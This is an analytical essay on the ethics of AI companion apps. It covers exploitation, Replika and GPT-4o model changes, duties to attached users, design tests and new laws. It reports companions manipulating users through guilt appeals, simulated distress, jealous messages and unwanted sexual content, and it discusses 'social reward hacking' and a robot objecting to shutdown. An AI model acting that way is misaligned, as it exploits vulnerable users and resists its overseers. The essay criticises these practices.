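Philosophers often illustrate exploitation with a rescue. A motorist is stuck in a blizzard, and the only tow-truck driver for miles offers to pull her out for $2,000, when he normally charges $100. He doesn't lie to her or threaten her. She understands the offer, accepts it, and is far better off than if he had driven past. Most people still think he has treated her badly. The fault lies in the price, whereas manipulation is a fault in how someone gets another person to agree. So a company can't answer a charge of exploitation just by showing that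 its users consented and benefited.

### Whether a lonely subscriber gets a fair deal

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer judged a deal by comparing it with the terms that informed people under no special pressure would reach in a competitive market. If other trucks had been available, the motorist would have paid about $100. The truck driver could charge her $1,900 more only because the storm had left her with nobody else to ask.

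Replika cost $19.99 a month, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Suppose Leo pays that price for a companion app and feels less lonely in the evenings. When he signed up, he could choose among dozens of such apps, some of them free. On Wertheimer's account, the deal is probably fair, even though Leo was lonely and the company makes a profit.

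A year later, the same market no longer protects Leo, because he is attached to one companion that cheaper rivals can't sell him. If the company doubled its price, he would probably pay. It would then be in much the same position as the tow-truck driver in the blizzard, except that the company caused Leo's predicament by designing the features that made him attached.

Wertheimer's test is mostly about price, so it misses some complaints. In a 2003 book, the philosopher Ruth Sample argued that people also exploit others when they profit from them while neglecting what those others need to live well. On her account, a company could exploit Leo even at a fair price, for instance if it could see that he had stopped meeting his friends and responded by sending him more messages. Her account covers more cases but is harder to apply, because someone has to decide how much a seller should care about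 its customers' lives.

### The argument that companions are cruel

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) don't define exploitation, but their complaint is closer to Sample's than to Wertheimer's. They start from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", the pursuit of something that promises happiness but stands in its way. They think AI companions can work like this. A lonely man comes to rely on a companion's constant affirmation. Because the companion is so much easier to deal with than people are, he makes less effort with people and gets worse at relating to them. The company earns money from his engagement, so it can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve.

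Muldoon and Parke's most concrete evidence concerns marketing and sales. They reproduce Replika adverts from 2022 and 2025 and say that its maker, Luka, has explicitly targeted lonely men and people with childhood trauma. They cite an analysis of app-store reviews that found about 800 reports of Replika introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. Users of companion apps have also received voice messages that they had to pay to hear, with a note that sending one felt "a bit intimate". Muldoon and Parke add that companies make companions more appealing by drawing on stereotypes of women and Asian people as docile and eager to serve.

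The paper is theoretical and relies on other people's studies and reporting. It explains how companions could exploit people but can't show how many users get caught in the cycle. Muldoon and Parke also call these attachments "inherently unsatisfying", which is hard to reconcile with trials in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness. The French trial, in which daily AI conversations made people lonelier, fits their argument better. But its participants could use any AI they liked, and Muldoon and Parke leave general assistants out of their argument because the companies that make them have different incentives. If general assistants can make people lonelier too, exploitative design isn't needed to explain the effect.

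The financial incentive also depends on how users pay. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, so the average user has little reason to complain about the price. A company that charges a flat subscription earns the same from Leo whether he talks for ten minutes or five hours, and the five hours cost more to run. It needs him to stay subscribed, but it has no direct reason to keep him up all night. Advertising would give it a direct reason to keep him talking. The same firm thinks that social-media-style adverts could multiply revenue per hour by five, and a company that knows Leo is grieving would be well placed to sell him things.

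### Profiting from other people's needs

People generally accept that businesses can profit from need or distress, as bakers do from hunger, dentists from toothache and undertakers from grief. Some users of AI companions have few alternatives. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* quotes a neurodivergent user who found it "transformative" to have a space that adapted to their brain instead of the other way round. Refusing to serve such users for fear of exploiting them could leave them worse off.

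Wertheimer himself saw a puzzle here. If the tow-truck driver was free to drive past, it seems odd to say he did something worse by helping at a high price, since the motorist preferred that to being left in the snow. One answer is that once he stops, he could easily help her on fair terms, so comparing his offer with no help at all excuses him too easily. Similarly, a company that sells unwanted sexual messages to lonely people can't defend itself by pointing out that they would be lonelier without the app, because it could sell them the app without the messages.

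These replies show that selling company to lonely people is not exploitative in itself. But Leo's companion app loses a subscriber if he joins a choir and no longer needs it, whereas an undertaker doesn't lose money when a widow stops grieving. Private physiotherapists have the same conflict of interest as the app, and we expect them to discharge patients who have recovered. A good way to judge a companion company is therefore by how it responds when a user starts to need it less. It has profited fairly from Leo's need if it lets him gradually stop using the app, but it is exploiting him if his companion becomes needier whenever he has been out with friends.

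### What companies can do to attached users

Besides raising the price, a company can change a companion's personality, remove features or shut it down. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, including adults who had paid for it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues recount that companions that had flirted the day before now said "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

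OpenAI caused a similar upset in August 2025, when it changed ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which users found colder. De Freitas and his colleagues compared the two events in a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
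|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Because the mood changed so sharply at each update, the updates almost certainly caused the change. But the percentages are shares of posts, not users, and upset users post more than contented ones, so we can't infer from the study what share of all users grieved. The researchers also looked only at the words people used and didn't assess anyone's mental health.

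Emotional attachment was only part of the reason ChatGPT users campaigned to bring back GPT-4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign, #Keep4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment to the model. The researcher concluded that people protested mainly because OpenAI had forced them to switch. Someone who had built a working routine around GPT-4o could resent that without feeling any affection for the model.

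The largest shutdown so far came in July 2026, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew companion apps in China to comply with a new rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*). *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, and who cried for days and never got to say goodbye.

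None of these changes was exploitation in the ordinary sense. Luka and the Chinese firms were responding to governments, and they had more to lose than to gain by upsetting paying customers. A company can badly hurt attached users without taking advantage of them, so a rule against exploitation wouldn't protect people like Li.

OpenAI's next step is closer to exploitation. Within days of the protests, it brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers. Some people who had become attached to it while using it for free had to pay to use it again. Old models cost money to run, so charging for one can be fair. On Wertheimer's account, the charge would become unfair if OpenAI based the price on the most that attached users would pay. GPT-4o came with the standard subscription, which suggests that OpenAI did not do this.

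The reprieve lasted about six months. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI gave them about two weeks' notice, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised plenty.

### What companies should have foreseen

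Luka could have predicted much of the 2023 distress, because an update in December 2020 had already upset Replika's users by wiping what their companions had learned about them. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, analysed 14,081 Reddit records about Replika from 2017 to the start of 2021, most of them from before companions could hold a fluent conversation. The number of posts tripled after the update, and Vidler and Middleweek found that people described the loss much as they would a bereavement.

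Some of the researchers' figures are weaker than they look. They emphasise that half the records contained language of intimacy, but such language was one of the criteria for including a record in the analysis. Of the roughly 8,000 records that reported a fault, only 976, or about 12%, also contained it. The search for "I love" would also have picked up "I love this app". The average sentiment score was still slightly positive after the update, so the evidence of grief comes from the researchers' reading of the posts. Even so, anyone at Luka who read the forum that winter would have known that some users found a reset very distressing.

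### What companies owe people who are attached

If Lange is right, a company that encourages people to rely on an AI companion takes on obligations to them. A retiring doctor's obligations are a useful guide. She doesn't have to keep practising for her patients' sake, but she does have to tell them in advance, pass on their records and help them find another doctor. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* likewise says that developers should acknowledge a duty of care to users who invest emotionally in AI companions, and should be clear about how long a product will last.

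Giving notice is the easiest duty to defend, since it takes little effort and helps even users who only want to finish a project. Sometimes a company has to act at once, for example if a companion is encouraging people to harm themselves. Luka had a serious reason to act quickly to protect children. But the Italian authority gave it 20 days to meet its requirements, so it could at least have told adults in other countries what was about to happen and why.

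Some evidence suggests that preparing users helps. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions on several platforms. Signs of anxiety, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse where users had little support through the transition. This is only a correlation, and companies that offer no support may also make harsher changes.

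Users should also be able to take their history with them. Li's 700,000 words of conversation are a record of two years of her life. But an export wouldn't necessarily preserve the companion. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues cite research in which people thought a change in morals or personality altered who someone was more than memory loss did. A new model given all of Li's messages may therefore still seem like a stranger to her.

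An export can also protect users from high prices. If Leo could move his companion's memories and persona to a rival app and find the companion recognisably the same, the company could no longer charge him whatever he would pay to avoid losing it. Keeping a phone number when changing networks protects customers in much the same way.

It is harder to demand that a company keep a companion unchanged. Running an old model for a shrinking group of users becomes expensive, and the model may have faults the company should fix. GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic than the model it replaced, and OpenAI has no duty to keep flattering people because they bonded with GPT-4o. Restoring a model may not restore the companion. According to Futurism's *404 Boyfriends*, some users still found their partners changed after OpenAI brought the earlier models back. A reasonable duty would be to keep a companion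 stable for any period users have already paid for, unless it is dangerous, and to refund them if the company changes or withdraws it.

### How to end a relationship with an AI

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no major companion platform had deliberately designed an ending. They used a language model to search five Reddit communities for posts about losing a companion, then read about 800 of them closely. How people coped depended heavily on whether they thought the loss was permanent. Those who thought they could reverse it often got stuck trying. One user kept feeding old conversations and letters into new chats, knowing the companion would "glitch, and die again". People who accepted the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

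Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure. One, who had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, left to live more fully offline. Choosing the ending may not have caused the closure, because people who choose to leave are probably readier to go. The pattern is still a good reason to let users decide how and when to say goodbye in whatever time remains.

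Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed some endings as illustrations rather than tested remedies. Their companion is a small cloud, a shape they chose because clouds don't last. When a user has managed something difficult, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider finishing, then shows them the skills they have practised. A forum summary of the research, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, lists further recommendations, including gradual "sunset modes" and readable chat exports.

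A company that shuts down a companion should also address users' guilt. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study of 582 Reddit posts in which Replika users felt that Replika had needs they had to look after. Someone who feels this way may worry about what the shutdown will do to the companion. If the company believes that the software can't suffer, it should say so plainly, and it shouldn't let the companion plead for its life. It also shouldn't charge extra for a farewell, because people find it especially hard to refuse a price when they are saying goodbye.

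### Bonds the company never intended

OpenAI didn't market GPT-4o as a partner, and many of the people attached to it weren't looking for one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people in public debates wrongly think of emotional support from AI as something a lonely person deliberately seeks from a companion app.

Lack of intent matters to whether a company has exploited anyone, but it matters less to how the company should behave once it knows that users are attached. Suppose a village shopkeeper realises that several elderly customers come in mainly to talk. He never offered to be their friend and may close the shop when he likes. He doesn't have to find them new friends, but it would be callous to close without a word when he could easily put a sign in the window a month beforehand.

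Makers of general assistants are in roughly his position. They owe users advance notice and a way to export their data, which are cheap to provide and useful to everyone. They have less of a duty than a company that sold the relationship to provide continuity or a carefully designed farewell. OpenAI could plausibly say in August 2025 that it hadn't expected so much grief over a model. By February 2026 it could no longer say that, and two weeks was short notice for people it knew were attached.

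### Whether preserving a companion prolongs dependence

Knox and colleagues' list of potentially harmful traits of AI companions includes that companies can discontinue them and that relationships with them have no natural end. Protecting users from one of these harms can worsen the other. A company that keeps an old companion running indefinitely for the users who need it most may prolong their dependence. Bringing a companion back after protests could also teach users that a loss is never final, the belief that kept some of the people in Poonsiriwong's study stuck.

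But grief at losing a companion doesn't prove that a user was harmfully dependent on it. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, notes that the available evidence doesn't establish emotional dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder. So a company that switches off a companion can't cite its users' grief as evidence that they are better off without it.

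The same uncertainty is a reason against companions that decide when their users have outgrown them. The cloud's invitation to finish might suit a shy student who wanted to practise talking to people. But Leo is a competent adult who may simply like his evenings with his companion, and if he ignores the invitation, it shouldn't be repeated every week.

When a company has to close a product, it can reduce the risk of prolonging dependence by setting a date and keeping to it. Until then, the companion should behave as it did before, without becoming more affectionate or making last-minute offers, so that users can wind down the relationship at their own pace. OpenAI instead withdrew GPT-4o, brought it back and later withdrew it again, so some people lost the same companion twice.

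## Which design limits the arguments support

Fewer people would suffer when a companion changes or is shut down if companies took more care over how users become attached. Most companion apps have some features that help users and others that mainly keep them using the app, so it makes sense to judge each feature separately. The arguments about drugs, manipulation, consent and exploitation suggest four tests.

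### Four tests for a feature

A feature should still give users what they want from it once they understand it. This test follows from the requirement that consent be informed, and from the view of Susser and his co-authors that manipulation is hidden influence. Ruth would find it just as useful for Milo to remember her sister's name if she knew exactly what the app stored. She would be less likely to wait for Milo's "one more thing" if she knew it was meant to keep her talking. Guilt works even on people who know that software is producing it, so a feature doesn't pass the test just because it still influences the user. Klenk would still find the test too easy to pass, because a feature can pass even if the company didn't care whether users had good reasons to respond.

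A feature should also be worth having even if it doesn't lengthen use. The argument about exploitation supports this, because a company that would drop a helpful feature because it shortened conversations cares about its users' needs only as a way to keep them using the product. Wertheimer would probably reject the test, since on his account a company that charges a fair price exploits nobody, whatever its motives. A novelist might object too, because cliffhangers exist to keep people reading and readers love them. Enjoyment has to count as a benefit, but longer use is poor evidence of it, since people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less.

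Companies must not deliberately make it harder for users to leave, because consent counts only while people can withdraw it. Leo will be sad to lose his companion whatever the company does, so his sadness doesn't breach this limit. A plea to stay does, because the company could remove it without making the product any worse for him. Savulescu and Sandberg's support for love drugs need not conflict with the limit, even though the drugs are meant to make people less inclined to leave a marriage. A couple who take them bind themselves to each other, while the user of an app is the only one bound.

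Finally, a feature should suit the most vulnerable user likely to encounter it, such as a 14-year-old or someone whose husband died last week. Companies can foresee that such people will use their products, so the duty of care that Voinea and her colleagues describe supports this test. Earp and Savulescu's defence of adults' freedom counts against it, because adults would end up with products made for children. But the test considers only users likely to encounter the feature, which removes much of this objection. If a feature is off by default and behind an age check that works, few children will encounter it, and the company can design it for adults. So a company needs to restrict a feature that fails only this test, but redesign or remove one that fails any of the others.

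### Verdicts on seven features

| Feature | Works if understood | Worth having without longer use | Free to leave | Suits the least protected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated distress at leaving | Rarely | No | No | No | Remove |
| Claims to have feelings | As fiction | As fiction | If it never claims to need the user | No | Only in fiction the user chose |
| Memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, if users can export it | With controls | Keep, under the user's control |
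| Messages the AI sends first | If requested | If requested | If easy to turn off | No | Off by default |
| Unconditional validation | Doubtful | No | Usually | No | Accept feelings, question judgements |
| Romantic personas | Yes, if chosen | For some adults | Depends on the script | No | Adults who ask |
| Encouraging human contact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Keep, with tact |

Simulated distress is the least disputed case, but Knox and colleagues allow two exceptions to their advice against showing vulnerability, fear or suffering. The first is for products whose benefit depends on looking after them, such as a virtual pet. This seems reasonable if the pet droops when it is hungry, but not if it droops whenever its owner closes the app. The second is for designers who genuinely believe that their system has moral status. If they are right, its distress may be real, and they should decide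 whether to sell the system before deciding what it should display.

Claims to have feelings are harder to set limits on, because some adults want a character who has them. These claims can strongly affect people. In an experiment that Knox and colleagues cite, people left a small robot on more often when it fearfully objected to being switched off than when it made no objection, and many said they had felt compassion for it. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* asked her companion whether it would look for her if it entered the real world. It said it would find her right away, and she concluded that it "probably really did love me". A company can allow such lines in a story that the user has chosen, as long as the companion steps out of the story when someone sincerely asks whether it is real. The answer should match what the company believes, including any uncertainty about whether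 its software feels anything.

The evidence suggests that chatbot memory is less dangerous than it looks. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes capping what chatbots remember between emotional conversations, on the grounds that memory speeds up attachment. But memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, and a cap could force a widow to explain her bereavement again every night.

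Giving users control is a better limit, and *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends it for teenagers' companions. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), an interview study of 14 users of companions and virtual characters, clarifies what users need to control. One user was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold ones. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between permission to keep information, to use it, and to mention it. Milo could remember that Ruth hates talking about her divorce and use that to avoid the subject.

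They turned these distinctions into instructions that tell a model to check each memory before using it. Across 400 pairs of replies, two AI judges preferred the replies written with the instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. Users haven't judged the replies yet, so the result is only a sign that the idea is practical.

When an AI sends the first message, what matters most is whether the user asked for it. A reminder to take a pill can be very useful. But *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a woman whose AI companion sent notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend's city, asking why she was with him and adding "I could be better." Companies should leave such messages off until the user chooses what they are for and when they may arrive, and should stop sending them if the user stops replying. Some isolated people who would enjoy a morning greeting will never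 find the setting, so the app could offer it once at sign-up.

De Freitas wants companions to keep validating users because feeling accepted helps people feel secure, while Knox and colleagues want companions to voice gentle disagreement. A companion could do both by accepting what people feel without endorsing everything they do. Cheng and colleagues built something close to this for their experiment on flattery. They instructed the non-flattering chatbot to regard the user as in the wrong, but also to be polite and empathic and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate. A real product shouldn't assume that users are wrong. Because the experiment compared flattery with disagreement, it can't show how people would respond to a chatbot that judged each quarrel on its merits.

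Romantic personas can pass the tests for adults, provided that the user starts the romance. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one man wrote a scene in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, but the companion climbed into his bed before he had chosen a romantic relationship. *Frictionless Love* suggests stricter requirements for romantic companions in general, though its evidence comes from Reddit posts. A stronger reason for strictness is that romantic scripts offer many ways to make leaving painful. Some adults want a jealous boyfriend, and Character.AI has hosted a character with that description. A product can offer them one if the jealousy stays in the story and stops when they close the app.

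Almost everyone favours encouraging human contact, but a companion can do it badly. When one woman said that she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed but added, "But until then, you always have me." Regular prompts to call a friend could also hurt someone who has no friends, or whose family is violent. A more tactful companion would wait until the user mentions somebody and then ask about that person. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting companions join in conversations and activities with a user's friends and relatives, so that using the AI doesn't have to mean spending less time with them.

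### Three published frameworks

In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues asked what makes a relationship with an AI assistant appropriate. Most of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind. They used a low standard, counting a relationship as appropriate if it isn't inappropriate, and took four values from relationships between people.

| Value | What threatens it | Recommendations |
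|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Disturbing replies and bad advice | Test for both before release, and monitor the effects on users afterwards |
| Flourishing | An assistant so agreeable that users stop growing | Study how far to personalise, whether to limit time, and whether to serve immediate wants or long-term interests |
| Autonomy | Exploiting emotional dependence | Never design for dependence; test for it even when nobody intended it; give users real choices without overwhelming them |
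| Care | Users relying on a product whose maker has no commitment to them | Plan for discontinuation, involve users in design, and work with relevant experts |

They recommend most firmly against designing for emotional dependence, for example by making users believe that an assistant missed them. They suggest learning from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. They mostly list questions about flourishing for future research. They also note that any test that looks only at the user is incomplete, because a relationship might be good for a father and still be inappropriate if it leads him to neglect his children.

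Knox and colleagues describe 18 potentially harmful traits of AI companions, trace each to possible causes such as commercial incentives, and recommend ways to reduce the harm. They say companions should complement human relationships, support conversations with several people at once, respond warmly when users are busy, and allow relationships to end without guilt. They also say companies should track signs of harm, such as social withdrawal, and disable romance for minors. They stress that most of the causal links are hypotheses, so the list is better as a guide to what to test than as proof that any trait is harmful.

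Some of their suggestions also conflict with one another. They want companions to be open about being software, but one of their model replies begins "It gives me calm to know" that the user is strengthening other relationships. They also propose that a companion might develop a preference for rest, or leave to explore other relationships. In each case the companion claims to have feelings, though for a kinder purpose. Another model reply, "Enjoy your time with friends!", supports the user just as well without claiming any feelings.

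In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) focus on developers' aims rather than individual features. Developers usually try to make an AI serve its users' existing goals. Socioaffective alignment also takes into account that the relationship itself changes those goals. The danger is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations, more disclosure or higher ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing, whether or not anyone intends it.

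The paper sets out three dilemmas: whether to satisfy people now or help them later, how to keep their choices their own, and how to balance AI companionship against human company. Its suggestions include "friction by design", which means deliberately making some help harder to get so that people keep their own abilities, and tools that alert users to patterns they wouldn't endorse if they noticed them. The paper doesn't judge particular features, but it explains why a company can't settle the matter by asking users whether they are satisfied.

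### Keeping security, removing neediness

De Freitas's proposal is the simplest. Designers would keep what supports secure attachment, including constant availability, validation and empathy. They would remove what destabilises it, such as abrupt updates and inconsistent responses to crises, and anything that exploits the user's urge to give care, such as guilt appeals. An auditor would ask whether each feature draws on the user's need for comfort or their urge to care for others, and whether it supports the user or makes leaving harder.

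The second question is more useful than the first, because the hint that there was one more thing to say plainly made people slower to leave, even though it worked through curiosity rather than a need for comfort or an urge to give care. None of the arguments about consent, manipulation or exploitation makes attachment to software wrong in itself, so De Freitas is right not to aim at preventing it. His list of features to keep will still worry anyone who thinks such attachment is bad in itself. Replika's chief executive, whom Kirk and colleagues quote, once described something that is always there and never criticises, and asked "how can you not fall in love with that?"

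### What restraint costs

A colder product may fail people when they most need it. An article in Stuff gives the example of a chatbot that insists on changing the subject when someone says they feel depressed, which is clearly wrong for a chatbot acting as a friend or partner. Nguyen and colleagues found that some users were distressed because their companion seemed to give them too little attention or care. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. These are self-reports, but if even a few are right, making every companion distant could lead to deaths.

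Most of the limits, however, still allow an AI to be warm. "That sounds awful, what happened?" is warm and about the user. "I've been worried sick about you" is about the AI, and it gives the user someone else's feelings to manage. A company could remove nearly all statements like the second and keep those like the first.

In the trial, people became most attached when the AI was moderately warm, so a company that toned down a gushing companion as a compromise might strengthen the bond. The trial didn't show which aspect of the warmth was responsible. Until researchers vary those aspects separately, a limit on what the AI claims about itself is easier to defend than a limit on how friendly it sounds.

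Friction has a different drawback, which is that users may find it intrusive. Someone who plays online chess for four hours would resent a pop-up asking whether they had considered seeing a friend, and Leo may feel the same about his evenings. Manzini and colleagues consider gentle notices for adults after prolonged use and firmer time limits that parents can set for children. This division is sensible, especially if adults can turn the notices off. Knox and colleagues also suggest time-outs after a user has been abusive, to discourage habits that might carry over to how they treat other people. A time-out could harm someone who swears at a chatbot while in crisis, so the app would first need a reliable way to recognize a crisis.

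### Whether to aim for long-term endorsement

All three frameworks treat users' choices in the moment as unreliable. Knox and colleagues compare satisfying those choices to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to quit. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of warm chatbots faded over the month, so developers who train on first impressions will overestimate how much people will like such a chatbot later.

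Designers could instead aim for what users would endorse in the long run. Manzini and colleagues describe ideal preferences, the ones people would have if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. Nobody can observe these directly, and asking a user after a year raises the same problem as Ruth's case, since her attachment to Milo may be what makes her glad.

A company could get better evidence by combining several measures. It could record what users want at the start, give randomly chosen groups different versions of a feature, and ask users what they think of it after a few weeks without the app. It should include people who quit, because those who stay are the most likely to approve. It could also measure things that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the product, such as how often users see friends. Users would have to agree to the study, and some would refuse a break from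 a companion they rely on, so the most attached users would be underrepresented.

Even a good measure would be risky as a training target. If developers rewarded a model whenever users were glad a year later, the model might learn to make them glad by changing what they value, much as Alma changed Reynolds. It would be safer to keep the measure out of training and use it to decide which features to release. A company might then find that after a month away, people still wanted their companion's memory and jokes, but did not want it to say it had missed them.

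## How laws and companies set limits

A company might keep its chatbot saying "I missed you" even after learning that users don't need to hear it, because the line sells subscriptions. Since 2025, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and China have begun to make some of these decisions for companies. They disagree about what is wrong with designing for attachment, so they also disagree about what to restrict.

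| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who it protects | What it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Everyone | Manipulation and exploitation likely to cause significant harm |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Minors | Simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependence; memory |
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Everyone, minors more than adults | Mistaking software for a person; suicide and self-harm; sexual content for minors |
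| New York S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026, in force 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone who hasn't passed an age check | Twelve features, including simulated emotion and flattery |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Introduced 15 July 2026 | All users | Excessive dependence, very long sessions, obstructing exit |

### Manipulation and exploitation in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains two bans that could apply to AI companions. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The other covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

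The harm requirement excludes many tactics. No court would find that Jessie's hint, which kept people for little more than a minute, did significant harm. A regulator would have to show that such moments add up to serious harm over months of use. Companies could also argue that the word "purposefully" exempts tactics that emerged from training, although the Act otherwise counts a system's effects as well as its objectives.

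It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as a vulnerability. The Act's examples of a vulnerable social or economic situation include extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. A grieving widower like Leo doesn't obviously fit, even though his grief is what a company would exploit.

Negreiro and Anaç (2026) explain in a briefing for the European Parliament that the EU has no law specifically about AI companions, though its rules on data protection and online platforms may apply. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report for the European consumer organisation BEUC, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI and found gaps in EU protection. Lawyers also disagree about what kind of product a companion is, and Gennari and Palmieri (2026) describe its legal classification as uncertain even when people use it for something close to mental health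 care.

Enforcement is also difficult because the harm happens in private conversations and affects some users much more than others. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* adds that studying these harms in a clinic would legally make the chatbot a medical device, which blocks the research regulators need. Without that research, a ban that depends on significant harm is hard to enforce.

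### What disclosure laws require

California's SB 243 was the first US state law written specifically for companion chatbots, according to the law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*, a company may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Companies must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit material, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's message about another bill, which a California Legislature analysis reproduces.

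These duties mainly address confusion and physical danger. Under SB 243, Leo's companion could tell him every night that it missed him, as long as he knew it was software.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve state companion chatbot laws passed by September 2026 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Ten also add protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation and dependence. Connecticut goes further and forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

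How a law defines the products it covers matters as much as the duties it imposes. People get most of their AI companionship from general assistants, so a law that covers only products sold as companions would miss most of it. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) concluded that separating companions from other chatbots makes little sense for policy. Tech Policy Press similarly criticizes British plans for age checks on features designed for sexually explicit interaction, because people also become dependent on ordinary assistants that imply they have emotions. But companies have a strong interest in narrow definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology firms have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

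### Rules against simulated relationships

The EU KIDS Act would regulate how a chatbot relates to a child as well as what it tells them. Article 14 would require companies to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that this duty would cover general chatbots as well as companions if minors can use them. Social networks and games could not switch a chatbot on automatically or encourage minors to use it. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to play "human friends" to minors.

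The proposal is not yet law and would need the agreement of EU countries, as TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* noted two days before the Commission presented it. Parents would control under-15s' access to chatbots through special tools, although the article's headline suggested a ban.

Parents may not be well placed to guide their children's use of AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly. According to parents, the figure was 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use.

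New York instead listed the features it considers unsafe. S9051B, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars companies from offering twelve kinds of feature to minors. Several closely match the features that foster attachment. A chatbot may not suggest that it experiences human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter, or ask unprompted about the user's feelings. The law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, with exceptions for customer service, internal business tools and some narrow technical products. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

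In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) says the bill sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users stop using them. The ban on that is easy to defend, but the bill's list of banned behaviors also includes much milder ones. Because the list covers playing fictional human characters, a 16-year-old may be unable to interview a chatbot playing Lady Macbeth for an English class. The ban on personal opinions applies even when the user asks for one, so the chatbot might not be allowed to say which of the student's two opening paragraphs it prefers.

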